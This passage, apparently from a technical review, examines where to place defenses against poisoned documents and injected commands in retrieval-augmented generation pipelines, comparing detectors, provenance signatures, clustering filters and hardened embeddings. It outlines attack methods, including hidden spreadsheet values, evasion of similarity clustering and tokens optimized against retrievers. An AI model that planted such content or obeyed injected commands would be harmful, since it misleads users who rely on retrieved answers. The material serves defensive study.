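# Where in a retrieval pipeline to place defenses against poisoned content

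## How a retrieval pipeline works and how planted text gets through it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and a language model writes its answer from them. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says it was meant to reduce the plausible falsehoods and outdated knowledge of models that work from memory. Web search assistants and company help desks now rely on RAG.

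Retrieval means that anyone who can edit a wiki page, post to a site that a crawler visits or drop a file into a shared folder may be able to put text in front of the model and influence its answer. Poisoned content is text that someone plants in the document store to change what the system answers or does. MITRE, an American research non-profit, covers two kinds in the *RAG Poisoning* entry of its catalog of attacks on AI systems: false-fact poison, which asserts a wrong answer and contains no command, and injected instructions, which tell the model what to do.

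A defender can try to stop either sort at several points between when a document arrives and when the system writes an answer. These points differ mostly in what the defender has to work with, so it helps to follow one document and one question through the whole pipeline.

### From page to answer

Suppose a user asks for the area of a basketball court. *A Model-Based Approach to Shot Charts Estimation in Basketball* (2024) gives the dimensions of an NBA court as 94 by 50 feet, which makes the area 4,700 square feet. The store contains an honest page with those dimensions, but an attacker has added a page that gives the area as 5,000 square feet, a round number close to the correct one. Honest pages can also disagree, since a court under international rules is 28 by 15 meters, or about 4,520 square feet, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a page was planted.

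Ingestion is all the work done on a document before anyone can search it. The system fetches the page and parses it, stripping away the layout and keeping the plain text. At this point a defender has all the available information about the document: the full text, the original file with its formatting, and its provenance, the record of where it came from and who could write to it. But nobody has asked the question about basketball yet, and the page may be one among millions, so the defender has no particular reason to check this number rather than another.

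Next the system cuts the text into chunks, which it embeds, indexes and retrieves as single units. Mu and colleagues describe the choice of chunk size as a compromise, because large chunks scatter the model's attention and small ones break up the meaning. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of defenses that act at question time, uses 150-word chunks of legal contracts in one of its test collections. At that size, a long article on court dimensions becomes a dozen chunks, and the figure for the area can end up in a different chunk from the sentence that names the league. Later stages usually handle only the chunk, so a defender who wants to recover the article needs the pipeline to have kept a link to it.

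An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The honest and planted chunks are both about the size of a basketball court, so their vectors will tend to be close, and the distance between them doesn't show which figure is right. A defender can, however, search the whole store for chunks whose vectors are suspiciously close to one another. The index, the last part of ingestion, arranges the vectors for fast search.

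Now somebody asks the question. The system embeds it too, and the retriever returns the stored chunks closest to it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defenses, describe two steps: the retriever scores every stored text for its similarity to the question, then keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores. A common score for the *i*-th text is

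$$s_i = \frac{\mathbf{v}_q \cdot \mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_q \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}$$

where **v** with the subscript *q* is the vector of the question and **v** with the subscript *i* the vector of the text. This is the cosine of the angle between the two; some systems use the dot product, the top line of the fraction, by itself. The defender's situation has turned around. The question is known, only a handful of chunks need checking, and each has companions to compare it with: 5,000 now sits beside 4,700. But the rest of the article has often dropped out of view, along with its formatting and its author, and a user is waiting.

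Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each retrieved chunk together and reorders the chunks by relevance. An ordinary reranker offers little protection by itself, because a planted chunk that answers the question outright is highly relevant. The *k* highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer the user reads. This is the first stage where a defender can compare the answers the model gives from all the chunks, from each chunk alone, and from memory.

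### Two conditions for a successful attack

The planted page has to meet two conditions on this route, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) named the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. Later work uses the same names. The retrieval condition is that the retriever must return the planted text for the target question. The generation condition is that the text, once retrieved, must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues required it to do so when it was the only context.

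They tested the two conditions separately on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and found that neither is enough alone. The retriever always returned text that met only the retrieval condition, but the model gave the attacker's answer on 3 percent of questions. The retriever never returned text optimized only to steer a model, and the attacker's answer appeared on 2 percent of questions.

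Zou and colleagues tested an attack that met both conditions. They took 100 target questions from each of three datasets and planted five passages per question in stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The system passed five chunks to the model. Against Google's PaLM 2, an attacker with no access to the retriever or the model got the chosen answer on 97, 99 and 91 percent of questions, respectively. On the smallest store, the system retrieved planted passages for only 0.3 percent of 1,000 unrelated questions, and no answers changed, so an operator who monitored general answer quality would not have noticed the attack.

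These figures are dated. They come from 2023 models and a generous scoring rule, which counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model had placed the claim "in an alternate universe". *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) counts only responses that a judge marked as endorsing the planted claim. With five planted passages and no defense, the attack succeeded on 59 of 100 Natural Questions targets, with another 25 uncertain, and on 77 of 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. With one planted passage, the counts were 42 and 35. The two studies differ in more than the scoring rule, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much models have improved.

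Attacks can succeed much less often in other systems. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) is a thesis on an assistant for British building regulations that retrieves through a graph of linked facts. It reports that attacks with five planted passages per target succeeded on only 33 of 150 targets. One passage was enough to saturate retrieval, but the success rate kept rising as the attacker added more, so the obstacle was the second condition.

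An attacker can succeed without controlling most of the retrieved context, although a majority helps. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that most earlier attacks assume enough planted texts to outnumber the correct ones, which is often unrealistic. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted passages among the five retrieved on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48 percent of the time with one planted passage, 76 percent with two, 84 percent with three and 100 percent with five. Even the 48 percent rate is a serious failure, and *Prevented is Not Protected* finds that a single planted passage is usually enough to reproduce a successful attack.

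Part of the explanation may be that the honest chunks often don't answer the question. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that was asked how many seasons a television series had. The only retrieved texts that gave a number were two planted passages, and the model repeated that number. The basketball store has the same weakness, because the honest page gives only the dimensions, 94 by 50, while the planted page states an area. Such gaps should be rarer when more texts contain the correct answer, and *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes expanded datasets with more such texts close to each target question.

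### What there is to notice

For deciding where to place a defense, sorting attacks by which property of the planted text a defender could detect, and what they would need to detect it, is more useful than sorting them by the attacker's aim or point of entry, as surveys tend to do.

An injected instruction is the easiest kind of planted text to describe. It is worded for a machine, which would be out of place in an article about basketball courts. A defender can see this from a single chunk, without the question or any other document.

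False-fact poison has no such wording. If the attacker plants several documents for the same question, each may look ordinary, but they resemble one another more than honest documents usually do. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) embedded planted and honest texts and found that planted texts aimed at the same question formed tight clusters. A defender must compare documents to notice this, either across the store or among the retrieved results.

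A single document that states a false fact lacks even that signal. There are no other poisoned documents to compare it with and no injected command to find, only a wrong number. Recognizing the error requires information from outside the document: a second source, the document's provenance, or what the model already knows. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) calls this a practical scenario and distinguishes it from the case that similarity-based defenses assume. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests a one-document attack against five defenses, all of which act after the text is in the store.

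Some planted text is invisible to human readers. *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides text inside common document formats, where the parser extracts it along with everything else. A defense can detect hidden text by comparing the displayed page with the parser's output, but only while the original file is available. Hidden text may carry a false fact or an instruction, so this kind of planted text overlaps with the others.

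Finally, an attacker can spread the harm over several pieces that are each harmless alone, so a check that reads one piece at a time will miss it.

### Measures

Four measures recur in the experiments, and they do not convert neatly into one another.

- The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. It describes the whole pipeline.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a filter flags.
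- The miss rate is the share of malicious documents that a filter lets through. Papers usually call it the false-negative rate.
- The poison fraction is the share of the top-k chunks that are malicious. Zou and colleagues and Jin and colleagues call it "precision", which makes sense from the attacker's side.

Attack success rate counts only answers that match the attacker's, so a low rate does not mean that a system answers correctly. If the attacker's answer for the area of a basketball court is 5,000, a system that says 4,200 or refuses to answer still counts as a success for the defense. The rate can also overstate the attack's effect. In one group of 27 poisoned answers that *Prevented is Not Protected* examines, only 22 were new errors that depended on the planted text.

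A false-positive rate needs the size of the store beside it. Jin and colleagues measured 1.8 percent for their filter on the 2.68 million texts of Natural Questions, which comes to about 48,000 harmless documents flagged in a search for 500 planted ones. (They report that answers hardly suffered, because the store held much of the same knowledge several times over.)

Miss rates also mislead. A filter that removes four of five planted court pages has a miss rate of only 20 percent. But Zou and colleagues succeeded on roughly half their questions with one planted passage among five, so removing 80 percent of the planted pages would cut the attack's success by only about half.

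A filter affects the final answer through the poison fraction, the share of text that is planted, and retrieval raises that fraction. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, planted text made up between 1.5 and 2.3 percent of the stores but between 9 and 75 percent of the retrieved candidates. A filter before the index therefore receives a much lower share of planted text than a filter after the retriever, even when both look for the same thing. Fetching more chunks dilutes the planted text but does not remove the danger. With 50 chunks in the context, about a tenth of them planted, the attack by Zou and colleagues still succeeded on 41 percent of HotpotQA questions.

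### Where to put the defense

A defender can intervene at four points along the document's route. They can clean the store so that the page claiming 5,000 square feet never becomes searchable, or harden the embedding so that planted text no longer lands near the question it targets. They can also filter the results, when the question is known and the conflicting figures can be compared. Finally, they can accept that some poisoned text will get through and make the generator robust enough to answer 4,700 anyway.

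Research has not covered these stages evenly. Tran and colleagues sort defenses into retrieval, reranking, generation and tracing failures back to their source, with no separate stage for cleaning the store. Jin and colleagues include the store as a place to defend, alongside the retriever and the model, but call it largely unexplored. Xu and colleagues similarly find that defenses are concentrated in the later stages, with few upstream, where lasting harm begins.

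The fifth position is to use all of these defenses together. The case for this depends on the layers failing on different documents, so that a later check can catch a planted page that an earlier one missed.

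## The case for screening documents before they are indexed

If a defender deletes a poisoned page before it is indexed, such as one that gives a basketball court's area as 5,000 square feet, no later question can retrieve it, however the user words the question and whichever model writes the answer. This is the main argument for screening early, and Jin and colleagues make it most fully. The check also runs once per document instead of once per question, so it doesn't delay answers. It needs only the documents and an embedding model. An operator who rents a closed model such as GPT-5 or Gemini can't retrain it to ignore planted text, but can still clean the document store.

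Before indexing, the original file is also still available. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that once a pipeline has converted a PDF to plain text, a filter may be unable to tell that a sentence was invisible on the page.

Before documents are indexed, the defender does not know what users will ask and so needs a sign of poisoning that does not depend on the question. Researchers have proposed looking for invisible text, commands, missing or doubtful sources, and documents that resemble each other too closely.

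### Text that people cannot see

The text extracted from an Office file can differ from what a person sees when they open it. In an example from Li (2026), *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a budget spreadsheet stores its total as 1,000,000 but uses a number format that divides by a thousand for display. A person who opens it in Excel sees $1,000, while widely used text extractors pass 1,000,000 to the language model. Li examined ten extractors and found 19 places in the Office formats where at least one of them extracts content that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one omits content that a person can see.

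Li then built five attacks on these differences, none of which contained a command, and tried them on four chat assistants and four coding agents. Each system was misled by at least one. The number-format attack misled all four assistants and three of the four agents in at least nine trials out of ten. Li uploaded the files directly instead of planting them in a document store, but notes that an indexed file could change the answers given to people who never opened it. Scanning for commands would not catch the spreadsheet, and neither would scanning for hidden text, since the total is visible and only its size differs.

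Li's remedy, Prism, uses the file's markup to determine what a person would see and passes only that to the model. Visibility and number formats follow fixed rules, so Prism can check them in about half a millisecond per document. It sends harder cases to a slower component that renders the document with several engines and compares the results. This kind of cleaning removes hidden false numbers as well as hidden commands, and the defender doesn't have to decide whether hidden text is malicious. The drawback is that some invisible text has legitimate uses, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

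Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a detector to recognize PDFs with hidden instructions. They generated 29,322 files from 4,983 base documents and hid instructions in 9,774 of the files, for example in white or tiny type or outside the visible page. The rest were clean originals and harmless controls. Each injected file had a control from the same base document, which made it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing a template.

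Thienpreecha and Subramanian's best detector combined features of the file's structure with the extracted text. On 2,919 test files, it missed 2 of the 973 injected ones (0.2 percent) and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (4 percent). The best model that used only structure did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.651 against 0.960 for the combined detector. F1 combines misses and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. A model that used only the text scored perfectly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discount this result because the model relied partly on marker phrases and synthetic wording from their own generator.

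The combined detector depends partly on the wording of instructions, so it might well miss a hidden sentence that gives the wrong court area. The benchmark contains no hidden false facts to test this. The detector also had trouble with some unfamiliar ways of hiding text. When acrostics, which spell out a message in initial letters, were left out of its training, it ranked the injected file above its harmless control in only 42 percent of pairs, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The files were all synthetic single pages, and nobody adapted an attack to the detector.

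Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested how cleaning web pages affects the final answer. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with commands in places that readers don't normally see, and added two cleaning steps to the pipeline that could be turned on or off. The first, sanitization, strips hidden elements and risky attributes from the page's code. The second, Unicode normalization, converts characters to a standard form and removes invisible ones. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model followed a planted command.

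| Where the command was | No cleaning | Sanitization | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 |
| Text positioned off-screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 |

Each switch works on the hiding places it was built for and does almost nothing elsewhere, and neither helps with text hidden in labels for screen readers. Taking the better of the two cleaning results in each row gives an average attack success rate of about 10 percent, so using both switches would probably stop about 60 percent of the attacks that otherwise succeed. Guo and Wei got their lowest average, 4.7 percent, by adding a measure at the answer stage that makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence.

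Guo and Wei also tried the defenses on 2,350 pages from real blogs, product documentation and forums. When they switched to adaptive commands, the attacks' success rate rose from 12.0 to 15.8 percent with sanitization and from 19.1 to 22.2 percent with normalization. It also rose with no defense, from 22.7 to 28.9 percent, so the new commands were stronger. Of the attacks that survived the defenses, 49 percent used commands in the visible body of the page. Cleaning leaves such commands in place because it is designed to keep whatever a reader could see.

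### Classifiers that read one document at a time

To catch visible commands, a defender can run each document through a model trained to recognize them. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), or PromptGuard, is a small classifier with three labels: benign, jailbreak (an explicit attempt to override a model's rules) and injection (a command that looks out of place). Meta recommends filtering out third-party text that receives either of the last two labels. In Meta's tests, PromptGuard caught 99.5 percent of injections that resembled its training data. In a separate test on documents with embedded instructions, it caught 71.4 percent of them and flagged 1 percent of harmless documents.

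PromptGuard did less well in outside tests. Thienpreecha and Subramanian gave it the text extracted from their PDFs, and it found only a quarter of the injected files. Jin and colleagues ran it over six document collections, where it flagged an average of 27.9 percent of harmless documents. The rate ranged from 0.3 percent on a collection of scientific texts to 57.5 percent on the Wikipedia passages of HotpotQA.

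The injection label probably explains part of this. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard applied the label to inputs as harmless as "hello!", and that PromptGuard's developers considered the jailbreak label the closer match to prompt injection. Jin and colleagues counted both labels, as Meta had advised. Meta's successor to PromptGuard, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, has no injection label, so the 27.9 percent figure may not apply to it.

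*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) takes a more indirect approach, based on an earlier method called known-answer detection. The detector prompts a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then appends the document. If the document contains a command, the model may follow it instead of repeating the key, which reveals that the command is there. Liu and colleagues made the test more sensitive by training the model to be unusually likely to follow such commands. Training alternates between finding injected text that evades the current detector while still steering a target model, and updating the detector to catch that text.

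In the DataSentinel paper's own experiments, the detector flagged almost no harmless text and missed at most 7 percent of existing attacks. Against adaptive attackers, it missed at most 6 percent of attacks on six of seven tasks, but 87 percent on sentiment analysis, the labeling of a text as positive or negative. In that case, the attacker wanted the system to do its normal job but get the wrong result, which requires only misleading data and no command.

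False-fact poison works similarly, since the system still answers the user's question, but wrongly. Jin and colleagues found that DataSentinel missed 98.4 percent of documents from the black-box version of Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about the retriever. It missed 97.2 percent from the white-box version, which the attacker tunes against the retriever. More surprisingly, it also missed 69.8 percent of documents containing a plain command, probably because these commands apply only when somebody asks the target question, and the detector prompts for a key instead.

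PromptGuard did flag nearly two thirds of the black-box documents, but it can't have been checking their facts. Those documents contain the target question word for word, which may be enough to make them look like prompts. The results also varied widely between collections. On HotpotQA, PromptGuard flagged every black-box document, but also more than half of the harmless ones. It missed 99.8 percent of the black-box documents on ArguAna, a collection of arguments.

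A fluent falsehood gets past a classifier of this kind because the classifier judges only wording. "An NBA court covers 4,700 square feet" and "An NBA court covers 5,000 square feet" have the same grammar, tone and length, and neither tells a model to do anything. Separating them would require information about the size of a court. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes PromptGuard's targets as jailbreaks and instructions in third-party data that a model carries out by mistake, so false statements are outside its scope.

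Some older filters looked for clumsy writing instead of commands by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Mu and colleagues explain that this suited early poison, which was often garbled, but is largely ineffective against fluent text. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes single planted documents that lay out their own chain of evidence and include signs of authority, so they may look better supported than a genuine page. *Architecture Matters* (2026) uses a plausibly worded false statement both as an attack and as a stand-in for ordinary errors in a knowledge base, and no filter could tell those two apart from the text alone.

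### Signed sources

A defender who can't judge a claim can still check who made it. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, compares a document store to a software supply chain, where developers sign their code so that others can verify its origin and detect changes. In Patil's system, each document comes with a digital signature that covers a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content), the name of the source and the date. The store rejects documents without a valid signature. If the league signs its rule book, the store accepts it and rejects the unsigned, anonymous page about a 5,000-square-foot court, however well written that page is.

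Patil tested the idea on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The signature check alone cut the attack success rate from 13 percent to zero for outsiders and from 8 percent to zero for attackers with forged signatures. It made no difference against an insider with a valid key, who succeeded 8 percent of the time, or 11 percent after adapting the attack. A valid signature proves only that someone holding the key approved the document, so the check doesn't help if that person is lying or has stolen the key.

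To catch insiders, Patil compares each new document with those already in the store. The system flags a document if it covers the same topic as an authoritative one without nearly matching it, if too few existing documents resemble it, or if its embedding is far from the average for its topic. No attack in the main test succeeded when these comparisons were on, with or without the signature check.

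That result warrants caution because the test was small, the signatures were simulated, and the attacks rarely succeeded even without a defense. The first comparison, which Patil calls contradiction detection, measures how similar the topics are, so an honest correction to the rule book could trigger it as easily as a false one. Patil reports no false positives, but the setup lists no batch of harmless new documents that could have produced them, and the comparisons skip documents already in the store.

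Patil also found that the screening failed to stop 17.5 percent of attacks in which an insider changed single numbers in 20 existing passages, because the system compared only new documents. The altered passages were almost identical to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.996. Patil suggests recording each document's hash and requiring a new signature after any change. This would expose an unsigned edit, though an insider with a valid key could presumably sign the altered version. The comparisons also depend on the store being clean at the start. When 5 percent of it was already poisoned, 5.7 percent of attacks succeeded, and when 10 percent was poisoned, 12.9 percent succeeded.

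Many stores will contain unsigned documents, and Patil offers a bound for this case. If a share *p* of the documents has valid signatures and the attacker cannot forge one, the attack success rate should be at most (1 − *p*) times the rate without a defense. This holds when every document needs a signature, since outsiders then cannot add anything. The bound is doubtful for a mixed store because an attacker doesn't need a large share of the documents, as Zou and colleagues showed with five passages per question among millions. If 99 percent of documents have signatures but the store still accepts unsigned ones, the attacker can add five unsigned passages on court dimensions and may succeed just as often on that question.

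Provenance also protects less when many people can edit a trusted source. A record that a page came from Wikipedia remains accurate after somebody vandalizes the page. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system yet, and proposes weaker grades of assurance until they do, such as verifying the web address or cross-checking several official sources. Signatures therefore suit a regulator's library or a company handbook much better than a web search assistant. Even when signatures fail to stop an attack, they make it possible to trace a bad answer to the account that approved the document.

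### Comparing documents across the whole store

CleanBase, the method of Jin and colleagues, relies on the resemblance between documents planted for the same question, rather than on commands or sources. Suppose an attacker plants five pages that each give the area of a court as 5,000 square feet. CleanBase looks for them in three steps.

1. It embeds every document and links each one to its *k* nearest neighbors, with *k* set to 10. The result is a graph in which two documents have a link if either is among the other's ten nearest. The embedding model need not be the one the retriever uses.
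2. It removes all but the unusually strong links. To set the threshold, it takes a random half of the links and computes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of their similarity scores. It keeps only links whose score exceeds

$$\tau = \mu + z\sigma$$

with *z* set to 2.5. If the mean were 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.08, for example, the threshold would be 0.90.

3. It looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that all have links to one another, and deletes every document in them. If all ten links among the five planted pages pass the threshold, the pages form a clique. If some links fail, CleanBase still catches any three pages that remain fully connected.

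The second step is necessary. Without it, the method flagged 99.5 percent of the harmless documents in Natural Questions, because ordinary documents on a shared topic are often neighbors too. The comparison also has to continue after the first cleaning, because an attacker could add the pages months apart, and no clique would form until the third one arrived.

Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase with the two classifiers on six collections. The table shows average percentages for four of their nine attacks. The "override" documents contain a command and an instruction for the model to drop its current task.

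| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Plain commands missed | Override commands missed | Black-box PoisonedRAG missed | White-box PoisonedRAG missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
| DataSentinel | 0.4 | 69.8 | 19.0 | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| CleanBase | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 34.2 |

CleanBase has the best balance of errors, but its white-box results vary widely between collections. It missed 72.6 percent of the poisoned documents on Natural Questions but 0.2 percent on ArguAna. Jin and colleagues explain that the white-box attack tunes each document to the question separately and does nothing to keep the documents alike.

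CleanBase's miss rate also depends on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6 percent of black-box poisoned documents with its default model, 41.6 percent with a close relative of that model and 92.6 percent with ANCE, another common choice. A defender using a different embedding model would need to test CleanBase with it on known attacks before relying on the published rates.

#### What the error bounds assume

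Jin and colleagues also prove upper limits on the false-positive rate and the miss rate. Both proofs assume that the similarity of each pair of documents is drawn independently, from one distribution if both documents were planted for the same question and from another otherwise. They also assume a stricter graph than the experiments use by default, one that links two documents only when each is among the other's nearest neighbors. The limit on the miss rate holds only when at least three documents are planted per question.

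The independence assumption is unrealistic, since two documents that both closely resemble a third usually resemble each other. Cliques are therefore more likely than the proof implies, which helps the defender against planted documents but could also make the true false-positive rate on harmless ones higher.

The limits on the miss rate can also be loose. A planted document counts as caught if it forms a clique with two others, so three pairs must all pass the threshold. If each pair passes with probability 0.9, all three pass with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the limit cannot be lower than 27 percent.

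The limit on false positives depends on how often pairs of unrelated documents pass the threshold. With the 2.68 million documents of Natural Questions and *k* at 10, the limit is below 100 percent only if fewer than about two in a million of these pairs pass. Jin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a normal distribution cut at 2.5 standard deviations, which would let through about 6 pairs in a thousand and make the limit meaningless at that scale. The real share is probably far smaller, because CleanBase sets its threshold from nearest neighbors instead of random pairs, but an operator would have to measure it. The measured error rates are better evidence for the method than the theorems.

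#### Attackers who know about the comparison

An attacker who knows how CleanBase works can make the planted documents less alike or plant fewer of them. Jin and colleagues tested both methods. In the black-box test, a language model rewrote the documents for each question to make them as different from one another as possible while keeping their meaning. CleanBase's average miss rate rose from 5.7 to 20.3 percent, but it still reduced the rewritten attack's success rate from 46.8 to 20 percent of questions.

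The white-box attacker also knew the detector's embedding model and tuned the documents to stay close to the question but far from each other. CleanBase missed 96.1 percent of these documents and barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 38.7 percent of questions to 37.3 percent.

Jin and colleagues still describe CleanBase as robust because evading it makes the attack less effective. Without any defense, making the white-box documents less alike lowered the attack's average success rate from 48.8 to 38.7 percent, and from 90 to 60 percent on Natural Questions. Those are real reductions, but an attack that works on 60 percent of its targets is still serious. A defender might do better by keeping the detector's embedding model secret and different from the retriever's. The adaptive tests used the same model for both, so they don't show how much this would help.

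Planting fewer documents is simpler and requires no knowledge of the embedding model. A clique needs at least three members, so two planted documents cannot form one by themselves. On FiQA, a collection of financial texts, the black-box attack without a defense succeeded 42 percent of the time with five planted documents and 29 percent with two. Adding CleanBase did not lower the 29 percent rate.

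A single planted page has no other planted page to match. CleanBase could flag it only by accident, if it closely matched two legitimate pages that also matched each other, and would then delete the correct figure along with the false one. Single-page attacks are well established. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* limits the attacker to one text per question and includes a version of the attack in which the text is written as general knowledge so that it can also affect related questions.

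A defender could recognize a lone false page at this stage by checking incoming data against authoritative sources, a proposal that Mu and colleagues describe. For example, the defender could check the area of a basketball court against the league's rule book. The check works only for facts that some authority publishes, and because screening happens before anyone asks a question, the defender would have to check every figure in every new page.

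## The case for hardening the embedding step

A planted page can mislead a model only if it is retrieved, which requires its vector to be close to the question's. A defender who can keep the vectors of planted pages far from those of the questions they target can therefore stop the attack without judging what the pages say. The same defense would work against a false fact, a command or something no classifier has seen before.

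Hardening the embedding step could also stop a single planted document, which CleanBase cannot detect. It takes relatively little computing because embedding models are usually much smaller than generators, as Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues point out in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025).

Attackers have several ways to bring a document closer to a question in embedding space, and some are easier to spot than others. Tokens optimized against the embedding model's weights usually look like gibberish. A copy of the question inside the document is readable but conspicuous, while a fluent paraphrase that scores well looks like ordinary prose.

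### Some embedding models are harder to steer

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested eight embedding models against an attacker with full access to their weights. The attacker planted 10 or 50 documents, each made of 50 optimized tokens, in collections of millions. The attack counted as successful if at least one planted document appeared in the top 20 results for a question the attacker had not used to optimize them.

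With 50 planted documents, the attack on Contriever, a 2022 model, succeeded for 89 to 99.5 percent of questions, depending on the collection. The same attack succeeded for 6 to 55 percent of questions against BGE-M3, at most 11 percent against Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and none against gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. Switching embedding models may therefore be the simplest defense against this kind of attack.

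Contriever's weakness is partly due to its use of the dot product, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. An attacker can therefore raise a document's score by making its vector longer. Cosine similarity prevents this because it ignores length. The robustness of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct is harder to explain, since its developers have not published the training details. Li and colleagues tried two plausible changes on a smaller model, spreading its embeddings more evenly and letting it read text in both directions, but neither made it consistently more robust.

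They also planted documents optimized for one model in the collections of the other seven, where the attack succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of questions. Fluent text works across models much better. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a language model to paraphrase documents so that Contriever would return them, and three other retrievers returned the same paraphrases for 70 to 95 percent of questions. Gibberish tokens probably exploit quirks of one model, while a good paraphrase brings the document closer in meaning to the question, which is what every retriever is built to measure.

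### RAGPart: averaging over fragments

RAGPart changes how the system indexes and searches documents. It relies on the fact that a fragment's vector is usually close to that of the whole document.

1. It cuts each document into *N* fragments (five in the main tests).
2. It embeds each fragment separately.
3. It takes every combination of *k* fragments and averages their vectors. With *N* = 5 and *k* = 3 there are ten combinations, so each document gets ten vectors, one in each of ten indexes.
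4. When a question arrives, it searches all ten indexes and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

(Late chunking works the other way round, with the model reading the whole document before the system divides it.)

Suppose a flooring shop plants a catalog page in the document store. The page has little to do with the area of a basketball court, but one of its four fragments contains tokens optimized for a question on that topic. The similarity scores in the table are invented, and the system returns documents that score at least 0.60.

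| Page | Scores of the four fragments | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest page on court dimensions | 0.72, 0.68, 0.70, 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Catalog page, one fragment optimized | 0.95, 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Catalog page, two fragments optimized | 0.95, 0.95, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.61 |

If the system embedded the catalog page in one piece, the optimized tokens might pull the whole vector to a score of 0.80, well above the cut-off. After averaging, the page scores 0.45 and drops out. With the dot product, this calculation is exact, because the score of an average vector is the average of the scores:

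$$\mathbf{v}_q \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathbf{v}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathbf{v}_q \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$$

Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the average vector. That length is smaller when the fragments point in different directions, so the catalog page would not fall as far.

RAGPart itself averages the fragments in combinations of *k*, instead of all at once. With *k* = 3, the catalog page has four combinations, which score 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.28, so the page still misses the cut-off with every combination.

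The order of the steps matters. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried joining the text of the fragments first and embedding the result. Contriever then returned malicious paraphrases for 77 percent of questions on FiQA, the collection of financial texts, compared with 11 percent under RAGPart. When the text is joined first, the optimized part can still influence the whole vector.

As the table's last row shows, an attacker can respond by optimizing more fragments. Pathmanathan and colleagues calculate how many the vote should tolerate, on the assumption that a combination is harmful only if it contains at least two optimized fragments. If *n* of the *N* fragments are optimized, the number of harmful combinations is

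$$\binom{N}{k} - \binom{N-n}{k} - n\binom{N-n}{k-1}$$

and this should be less than half of all combinations. With five fragments in combinations of three, two optimized fragments make 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 harmful combinations out of ten, which is acceptable. Three make 10 − 0 − 3 = 7, which is not. This isn't a guarantee, because one very strong fragment might be enough to spoil a combination. The vote also selects several documents at once, so a planted document can get in without coming first.

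### RAGMask: hiding tokens

RAGMask looks for documents whose similarity to the question depends on a few tokens. It works on documents the retriever has already returned, so it overlaps with the filters that act on search results.

1. It retrieves more documents than the generator needs.
2. It divides each document into short segments, hides one segment at a time and measures the document's similarity to the question again.
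3. If hiding a segment lowers the similarity by at least a threshold *δ*, it deletes that segment. Otherwise it keeps it.
4. It scores the cleaned documents against the question and passes on the best ones.

Hiding the optimized tokens on the catalog page might lower the similarity from 0.80 to 0.35. RAGMask would delete those tokens, and the rest of the page would rank too low to reach the generator.

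Choosing *δ* is difficult. In one test on FiQA, the undefended system returned a malicious document for 95 percent of questions and a relevant one for 74 percent. With *δ* at 0.01 and segments of ten tokens, these rates fell to 7 and 66 percent. Raising *δ* to 0.1 brought the rate for relevant documents back to 74 percent, but the rate for malicious ones rose to 49 percent.

### What the two defenses gain and lose

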